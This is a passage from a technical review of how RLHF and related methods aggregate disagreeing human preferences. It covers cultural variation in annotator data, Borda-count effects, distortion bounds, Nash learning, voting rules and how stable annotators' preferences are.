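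Some of the variation among people must be chance. Each person answered only a third of the requests, or about seven per dimension if the two dimensions were equally common. If people had picked at random among the three selected answers, their scores would have varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores covered every request, so chance affected them less. But such random error would not push all 21 models to the same side of the middle.

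The models' uniformity also narrows the training data. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, which is roughly how developers produce options for annotators, the four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods learned each of the four kinds of value poorly from PRISM's original answers, and much better when the researchers replaced those answers with more varied ones. Recruiting annotators from more countries may therefore achieve little unless developers also give them more varied answers to choose from.

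Zhang and colleagues used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagreed.

### When several answers are acceptable

Asking people for their favourite answer also hides cases where they would have accepted more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

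The researchers wrote prompts on topics that recurred in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and generated three answers to each. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked every answer as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. The researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three accepted it. Of 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had more than one supported answer.

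One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three people who judged the answers accepted a practical one about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. If a developer keeps only the most accepted answer, the second is lost, although most of the judges accepted it. Across the study, 80% of the acceptances for the answers labelled C went to answers that did not win.

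The 79% is weaker evidence about Malaysian society than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one supported answer. About 18% would have had several unanimously accepted answers, close to the 21.5% that Chua and colleagues found. The result mainly reflects participants' willingness to accept about two answers in three. It doesn't show that different communities favoured different answers, and with 20 participants the researchers did not try to compare them.

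RLHF usually keeps some information about the runner-up, because the reward model scores it too. But a forced choice loses information. Someone who would accept both answers can leave the same record as someone who would accept only the first. For 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so an arbitrary rule had to pick the winner.

### Does tuning move models towards some populations?

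A chatbot's leanings might come from its initial training text or from later tuning. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after tuning. It used 245 opinion questions from international surveys to measure how closely each model's answer probabilities matched the answers people gave in seven countries.

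Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points before tuning, but matched American opinion better by 3.5 points afterwards. Its lean towards American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. Its match with American opinion relative to German or Australian opinion did not change significantly. Similar shifts appeared in all four tuned models, although only Llama 2 Chat had learned from people's comparisons of answers. The developers of the other three had used GPT-4 to judge answers, so a model can move towards American opinion without new human annotators.

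*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after tuning. The models were asked which side had acted more justifiably in disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border. After tuning, six of the seven shifted towards their developer's side, which for the three Western developers meant away from China. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, but a test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave a p-value of 0.032.

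Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, going from near neutrality to favouring China by about 18 to 1. But when Bladon and Bent asked it to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose China only about half the time, though its probabilities still favoured China. All seven models were small by current standards. Bladon and Bent also could not tell whether supervised fine-tuning or RLHF caused the shifts, so their title overstates their evidence about human feedback.

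Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, could separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training because they tuned the models themselves. They tested the models on 550 questions adapted from PRISM. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real conversations with an earlier chatbot raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. A different set of examples raised it by only 1 point and made supportive answers more likely. Subsequent preference training usually had less effect, because the chosen and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When the researchers built pairs with a clear contrast in values, preference training changed the model's stance. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that annotators can express preferences only about things on which the answers differ.

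Reward models match the opinions of some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores that seven reward models gave to possible survey answers into probabilities, and compared these with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education. Different reward models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, but the choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did. For PRISM's participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is a perfect match. These results need some caution because reward models learn to score full replies. Ryan and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions when they tested a reward model.

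One cannot infer annotators' opinions directly from a reward model's scores either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When these two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom". Across all ten, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

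A chatbot may not pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues found that one reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in opinion polls, but the chatbot trained with it did not rank them that way. They suspected this was because the training prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries.

### Values, wording or topics

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot in two countries. One version recommends what to do, and the other lists the options. Users ask their own questions and pick the more helpful answer. The version that recommends wins 60% of comparisons in the first country and 40% in the second.

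The difference could come entirely from the topics people raise. Suppose everyone asks about either shopping or family disputes, and in both countries 80% of users want a recommendation about shopping but only 20% want one about their family. If two-thirds of questions in the first country concern shopping, the version that recommends wins 60% of comparisons there (2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20%). If only one-third of questions in the second country concern shopping, it wins 40%. Yet the two populations have the same preferences on each topic. The developer should build one chatbot that recommends products and sets out options for families. Giving each country its overall favourite would make the chatbot worse at family questions in the first country and at shopping questions in the second.

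Now suppose users in both countries ask the same questions but understand "helpful" differently. In the first country, it means that an answer saves them time, and in the second, that it leaves them better informed. Both groups might agree that the recommendation is quicker and the list of options more informative. In that case, the developer should collect the judgements again, asking about speed and information separately, before changing the chatbot.

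If the gap remains when the questions are the same and the wording is clear, people may want different things from an adviser, and more data will not settle that disagreement. The developer could let users choose. It could set a different default for each country, though each default would go against the wishes of 40% of that country's users. It could also make one rule for everyone, but would then need to justify overruling a majority in one of the two countries.

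Defaults of this kind can also rely on stereotypes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas with World Values Survey results from ten countries. The models changed their advice when told the user's country, but on average it was still more individualist than the survey answers, by 0.76 on the study's scale. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85. In Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43, because the models followed a traditional picture of the country that no longer fits what people there say.

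Topics probably explain part of the regional differences in PRISM. People in the United States asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between background and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 1%. But topics cannot explain everything, because participants who asked nearly identical questions still differed in what they preferred. One such question, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious people.

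Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of requests and answers, so differences in topic cannot explain the variation they found. The answers also differed openly in the values they expressed, so the most natural explanation is that people's values differed. But people might still have judged the answers by different standards, for example whether an answer suited them personally or would suit anyone.

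### Agreement between countries and disagreement within them

These datasets probably exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary requests, because their creators were looking for disagreement. Kirk and colleagues steered two-thirds of PRISM's conversations towards values or controversy. Zhang and colleagues selected answers that expressed opposing values, and Chua and colleagues wrote prompts for which they expected people's backgrounds to matter.

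People agree much more about the basic qualities of a good answer. On average, PRISM's participants rated the importance of a chatbot being factual, fluent and helpful between 86 and 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of it reflecting their values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied much more. These ratings don't guarantee agreement about particular answers, because what participants said they wanted was only weakly related to how they later judged conversations. But their most common uses for chatbots included research, professional work and programming, where accuracy and competence matter a great deal.

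Even when countries differ, knowing a person's country may also do very little to help predict their answer. The 2026 work on adapting reward models to cultures includes a survey question about the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba. Approval ranged from 54% in Mexico to 79% in Chile, with Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela in between. Despite this gap of 25 percentage points, a majority approved in all five countries, so "approve" is the best guess for a person from any of them. Part of the gap comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up 22% of the Mexican sample and 13% of the Chilean one.

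Background predicts preferences better when the question is about group membership. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about Bumiputera privileges, which favour Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malays, 73% supported them, whereas 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A chatbot that assumed all young Malays supported the privileges would still be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

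## What does a single reward model do with disagreement?

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, A and B, and each answer has a utility, meaning how much it is worth to a user, from 0 to 1. For 60% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so a developer who wants to maximize average utility should choose B.

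RLHF favours A. Assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A with probability σ(β × (utility of A − utility of B)), where β sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At β = 5, the larger group picks A 92.4% of the time and the smaller group picks it 0.7% of the time. When a developer pools their choices, A wins 55.7% of comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(55.7/44.3), or 0.23 in A's favour. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.1, the tuned model gives A about 91% of the time. The smaller group then gets an average utility of 0.09.

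The reward model is only part of the problem, since a simple majority vote, or any other rule that follows the majority, would also pick A. Pooled comparisons carry too little information about how strongly people feel, because they look the same whether a population is divided or everyone in it has a weak preference. In a second population where everyone valued A just 0.046 more than B, A would also win 55.7% of the time, and it would be the right choice.

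*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The customers tend to prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little from the shorter answers, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

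### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

With three or more answers, the result also depends on which ones annotators compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of pairwise contests that each one wins. This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every answer faced the same mix of opponents, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins has the highest score.

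If three of five voters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A wins a majority against each rival, beating both B and C by 3 votes to 2. But B beats C by 5 to 0, so across its two matchups B gets 7 of 10 votes, while A gets only 6. The fitted scores put B ahead of A by about 0.3, which implies that B should beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the voters preferred B to A. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and λ = 0.1, the tuned model would give B about 20 times as often as A.

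If the developer removes C, A wins by 3 to 2, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B. Making C rarer can have the same effect. If annotators compare answers drawn at random, and A and B are equally common, A overtakes B once C makes up less than a fifth of the draws.

C comes directly below B in both rankings, as a clumsier version of the same answer would. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that a good voting rule should give the same result with or without clones, and that the Borda count often doesn't. This matters more for chatbots than for most elections, because a model that writes several answers to one prompt can easily produce two that are almost the same.

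Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents favoured each option, then calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136. In a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, the Borda count put first an option that was only the second or third choice of each political group. The options were survey answers, not chatbot responses, but the opinions came from real people.

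Shirali and colleagues call this tendency "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with an example about summaries. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the values for long and short. A third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If the types are equally common, the Borda count narrowly favours the medium summary, even though its average value is 1 and the other two average 1.33. But the medium summary is worth 1 to every user, while a long one is worth 4 to a third of users and nothing to the rest. Someone who cares about fairness as well as the average could reasonably prefer the result that Shirali and colleagues criticise.

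Pooling works under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers by average utility if users' departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer. Disagreement then acts like the random error that RLHF assumes. The example of A and B breaks both conditions, because users disagree more about A than about B, and those who like A most like B least.

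### How much average utility can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a ratio adapted from voting theory. The ratio is the best average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces. A method's distortion is this ratio for the population it serves worst. In the example of A and B, a policy that always gave A would have a ratio of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, but the ratio can be much higher for other populations.

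Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative that does not use a single score. Its preference model takes two answers and estimates the chance that a random annotator would prefer the first. Training is then a game in which two policies each offer an answer, and the policy whose answer annotators prefer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the five voters, that policy always gives A, with or without C. It also gives A for the 60% and 40% groups, although A has the lower average utility.

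No method can avoid this kind of loss completely. Suppose there are very many possible answers. About 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, the minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every answer wins half of its contests against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't distinguish between them. A method therefore has to guess, and will nearly always choose an answer whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

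From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues derive a lower bound on distortion for any method that gets one comparison from each user:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is large, this bound is about β/2. Nash learning achieves it exactly, so no method has a better worst case. If developers don't penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, RLHF's distortion is always higher than the bound but no higher than its square.

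| β | Chance that a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one | Nash learning, and the lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because their inconsistency reveals how much they care. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A hardly ever will. At a very high β, both always pick A, and the data no longer show the difference between them. Gölz and colleagues think a 1% chance of picking the worst answer over the best is plausible. This gives a β of about 4.60 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

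RLHF does worse when it penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and β = 5. For 97% of users, Z has a utility of 1, X has 0.2 and Y has 0. For the other 3%, Y has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Nearly every comparison includes Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, while X beats Z 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X. If the starting model almost never gives Z and the penalty keeps it that way, RLHF must choose between X and Y. It picks Y, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for X. Nash learning would compare X with Y directly and find that X wins 71% of the time.

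Gölz and colleagues proved that in cases of this kind the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and that the distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. But the example relies on annotators comparing answers that the starting model rarely gives. Developers often have annotators compare the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do in that case.

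The bounds also assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β and that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Someone who answers carefully and consistently therefore counts as caring more than someone who is tired or distracted. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and mostly assumes unlimited comparisons. Worst-case bounds also give little indication of how often developers will meet such cases. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, because some users can still get very bad results.

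### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed one remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns a probability to each of a set of evenly spaced scores. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that people disagree about an answer, or that annotators judged it by different standards.

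Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer for half the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. An ordinary reward model has no information about which criterion an annotator used. The researchers gave their models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each paired with one safe and one harmful reply. The ordinary model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model that judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

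The improvement came from using the predictions cautiously. Without that caution, the same distributional model scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. The test covered only the reward models' scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not report tuning a chatbot with them.

Judging an answer by its lowest scores gives priority to whoever likes it least. This makes sense when some annotators were looking for danger, but it would also penalize a frank medical answer that a few people find upsetting. The cautious rule would pick B over A if the model had everyone's utilities, because B's worst result is 0.5 and A's is 0. But the model learns only from comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method, including their own, can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons that don't record who made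 them.

### Recording who made each comparison

A developer can learn more by noting which comparisons came from the same person. The two populations described earlier each picked A 55.7% of the time. If everyone in a population has the same 55.7% chance of picking A, someone who compares the answers twice will pick A both times in 31% of cases (55.7% squared). If 60% lean strongly towards A and 40% lean strongly towards B, the figure is 51%. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of comparisons to estimate how much users differ, and then correct DPO's formula to allow for it. The correction is approximate, and it assumes that people judge afresh the second time, when they may simply remember their first choice.

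With more information, the developer can recover the right answer exactly. Shirali and colleagues suppose that every type of user judges every pair, and they keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works because the probabilities multiply, so their log-odds add. For example, if three people come from the group that prefers A and two from the group that prefers B, the log-odds of choosing A are 5 × 0.5, or 2.5, for each of the three and −5 for each of the two. The total is 7.5 − 10, or −2.5, so when all five agree, they choose B, the answer with the higher average utility, 92% of the time.

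However, all five would agree only about once in 2,100 attempts. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of user, any such method that is guaranteed to reach the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations, and had them judge answers from the Anthropic dataset. They fine-tuned a small Llama model. When trained on anonymous comparisons, the reward model agreed with the users' average preference 89.6% of the time, and the policy agreed 67.4% of the time. With labels from all three types of user, these figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gains are modest for such rich data. They could also query the simulated users about each pair repeatedly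 until all three agreed, which nobody could do with paid annotators.

### Personal and group models

A developer who knows what each person prefers can also give different people different answers. If the 60% get A and the 40% get B, everyone's utility is 1, above the 0.7 that B alone would achieve. One way to do this is to train a reward model for each user, but few people make enough comparisons for that, so a compromise is to train reward models for groups.

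*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that can overlap, such as those based on age and language. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group, updates the mixes after each comparison, and combines those of all the groups a user belongs to. It aims to ensure that, within every group, no single mix of answers would be preferred more than half the time to what the group's members receive.

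Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison from each person and used other ratings to measure how satisfied each group was. For the group that did worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 28% more utility than ordinary Nash learning did, but only 8% more than the group method did. Coffee is a favourable case, since tastes vary and one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else. They also proved that group membership cannot improve the worst case if it reveals nothing about people's preferences. The survey on Cuba in the previous section suggests that nationality is sometimes close to useless for predicting an individual's opinion.

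Personal reward models can also help a developer build a single policy. Shirali and colleagues suggest predicting every type's score for each answer, averaging the scores, and using the averages to decide which answer in each training pair counts as preferred. This uses all the data and can recover the average preference if the personal models are accurate. However, the developer has to train and store a separate model for each type, and Shirali and colleagues did not include this approach in their experiments.

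Conitzer and colleagues see drawbacks in building separate systems for separate groups. Doing so may divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions need one system for everyone. They argue that if the US federal government adopted two, it would effectively split the country. Systems with different goals could also conflict when they interact.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Developers who train one policy for everyone cannot avoid combining people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues argue that they should therefore choose the method deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from their members' preferences. They expect this to be fairer and to win broader acceptance. But the theory offers no single correct rule. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable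 conditions unless it always follows one person's ranking.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count elects C. Instant run-off, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Nash learning has to mix its answers when majorities form a cycle like this. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it would give B 64% of the time here, A 27% and C 9%.

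A developer could add an explicit vote at several points. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a chosen voting rule could combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could predict how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, and those predictions could serve as votes, during training or each time a user asks a question. The vote could also select several answers for the chatbot to list. Conitzer and colleagues did not test these proposals.

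Nash learning counts as explicit voting because it corresponds to a known voting rule called maximal lotteries, and it has had some testing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, reports that in Munos and colleagues' experiment on summarising text, a model trained this way beat the same model trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. The method is harder to run than RLHF because the developer has to solve a game between two policies instead of maximising one score. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee a high average utility. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, answer A wins most comparisons but has the lower average utility.

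Voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the five-voter election, two of the three voters who rank A first could pretend to prefer C to B. B's wins would fall from 7 to 5, and A would win with 6. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings, in which an annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but a rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the annotator wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the annotator gains nothing by exaggerating.

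*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, August 2026) describes how pooled RLHF already acts as a voting rule. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features, and that users make the same requests that annotators judged. Under these assumptions, a pooled model has the same effect on each person's average utility as a lottery that, for every request, picks an annotator at random and gives the answer that annotator chose.

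With the 60% and 40% groups, the lottery would give A 55.7% of the time, and the smaller group would have an average utility of 0.44. The equivalence holds for a model that picks answers with the probabilities its fitted scores imply, which in this example means λ = 1. It fails under stronger tuning. At λ = 0.1, the same scores give the smaller group an average utility of 0.09. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that as a model favors high-scoring answers more strongly, people whose preferences match the scores gain and people whose preferences run against them lose.

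Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that people cannot gain by lying if the system settles each request by a separate vote between two answers, and that RLHF has this property when annotators never choose by chance. Each request in their model has only two answers, so nobody can push one down by praising a third. Lying can help in the five-voter election because the developer there compares three answers and looks for the one with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that strategic feedback is not yet a major problem for chatbots.

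Settling each request separately can lower average utility. If a few people care enormously about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, the lottery usually follows the majority, and the loss has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose that the developer choose the policy with the highest average utility among those that leave nobody below a set floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

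The rules were compared using the choices of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, the dataset described in the previous section. Maximising average utility, pooled RLHF and the lottery each left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked between answers at random. A floor prevented such losses but lowered average utility, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of that reduction. The extreme cases in which the lottery fails badly did not appear in the data.

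A floor helps when people disagree about many things, because someone who loses on one request can win on another. It would help little if every disagreement were like the one over A and B, because on a single request, any lean towards one answer leaves the other side worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues also simplified their test by describing answers with 15 features and calculating the results from the annotators' estimated preferences, without retraining a chatbot. They acknowledge that people's preferences may not fit such a simple formula.

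### When one policy is right for everyone

For some requests, a user's preference deserves no weight, but these repairs would still give it some. If answer A gives the correct dose of a medicine and answer B gives a dose that 40% of users would like to be correct, their wish is no reason to give B. A personal reward model that learned their preferences well would be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy may be better for everyone when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. The argument is at least as strong when a user wants help hurting other people, because the victims have no say in that user's personal reward model.

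A single policy on matters of fact can still benefit from many kinds of annotator. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting as a way to settle factual questions, and argue that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. On factual questions, as with the risks of the fasting plan, annotators are giving evidence, so how much they like an answer shouldn't count.

A developer can also give everyone the same policy without pooling all judgements into one score. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on judgements of harm scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on all the judgements. But it scored the more helpful answer higher only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A developer could train separate models for helpfulness and harm and combine them with a stated rule, such as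 rejecting any answer above a certain level of danger before considering how helpful it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this works only if the developer knows which question each annotator was answering, and that annotators may apply different standards without anyone recording it.

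## How stable are the preferences that RLHF records?

Voting rules, group models and personal models all combine preferences, so they depend on each annotator having a preference. A developer can check this by asking an annotator the same question twice. If the answers differ, there could be several reasons, and the developer still has to work out which applies.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to leave their job and write a novel. One reply warns them about money, and the other encourages them. An annotator chooses the warning in March and the encouragement in June. She may have had no opinion either time and picked a reply just to finish the task. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. She may have formed a judgement on the spot each time, thinking about honesty in March and kindness in June. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. She may have changed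 her mind for a reason, perhaps after a friend took the same risk and did well. Or she may have spent three months using an encouraging chatbot and learned to expect encouragement.

RLHF treats all four cases alike. Each reply has won once, so the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0, as if she were indifferent. But if she had no opinion, the developer should probably discard both answers. If she was thinking of honesty one time and kindness the other, the developer should probably ask about each separately. If she changed her mind for a good reason, June's answer should replace March's. If the chatbot changed her mind, the developer has to decide whether to count June's answer.

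### What survey researchers already knew

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The paper draws on sixty years of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Later researchers found that survey results can change a lot when people can answer "I don't know".

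How a question is asked can also change the answer. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each one separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, and that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract political question. They also accept that an unsteady choice can carry information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. In their view, a model should not learn answers that reflect no preference or that depend on wording and order.

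### Repeated questions in chatbot data

Developers rarely show an annotator the same answer twice, so most preference datasets contain no test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and for near-repeats in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and counted two prompts as similar if their lists were close enough. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

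These rates are hard to interpret. For PRISM, a robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and gives a rate of 54.9%, and the researchers don't reconcile the two figures. Most of the 43,933 pairs may be different replies to the same message, which people have good reason to score differently. Four replies to one message make six pairs, so PRISM's conversations could produce up to 54,000 such pairs.

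In PluriHarms, the researchers found only seven pairs of similar prompts and considered just three equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues returned to the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM and kept those in which the same person had scored the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. In the 44 pairs that remained, the two scores differed by an average of 35 points. The researchers then judged what had caused each difference.

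| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63 and 85 |

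The 57% figure applies only to pairs that the researchers selected because the scores differed. They acknowledge that such a sample can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

The classification also depended heavily on the subject of each message. The researchers classed all 18 cases of greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight about facts, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks. Greetings and thanks almost had to count as non-attitudes, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the subject. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. That is a small sample to support what Ghafouri and colleagues argue, which is that these problems are common in value judgements,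 where they matter most for training.

Some of the changes may reflect the other replies on the screen. The researchers matched the message, the reply and the model, but they don't mention matching those other replies. A friendly greeting might earn 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones. Someone who uses the slider loosely could also still compare answers consistently, and RLHF usually relies on which answer a person prefers.

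### How much harm do empty answers do?

If people with no opinion answer at random, they shrink the gap between two answers' reward scores but don't favour either answer. In an earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators chose answer A, which gave it a lead of about 1 point. If another 40 people with no opinion had split evenly, A would have won 93 of 140 comparisons and led by 0.68. But people with no opinion may all lean the same way, for instance towards the longer answer. If all 40 had chosen B for its length, A's lead would have fallen to 0.09, and seven more people doing the same would have put B ahead.

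Both patterns appear among the PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Two of these prompts asked, in different words, how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out. Another two asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety controls. About 24% of people scored these more than 30 points apart, including one person who gave them 100 and 0, and the averages were 80 and 65.

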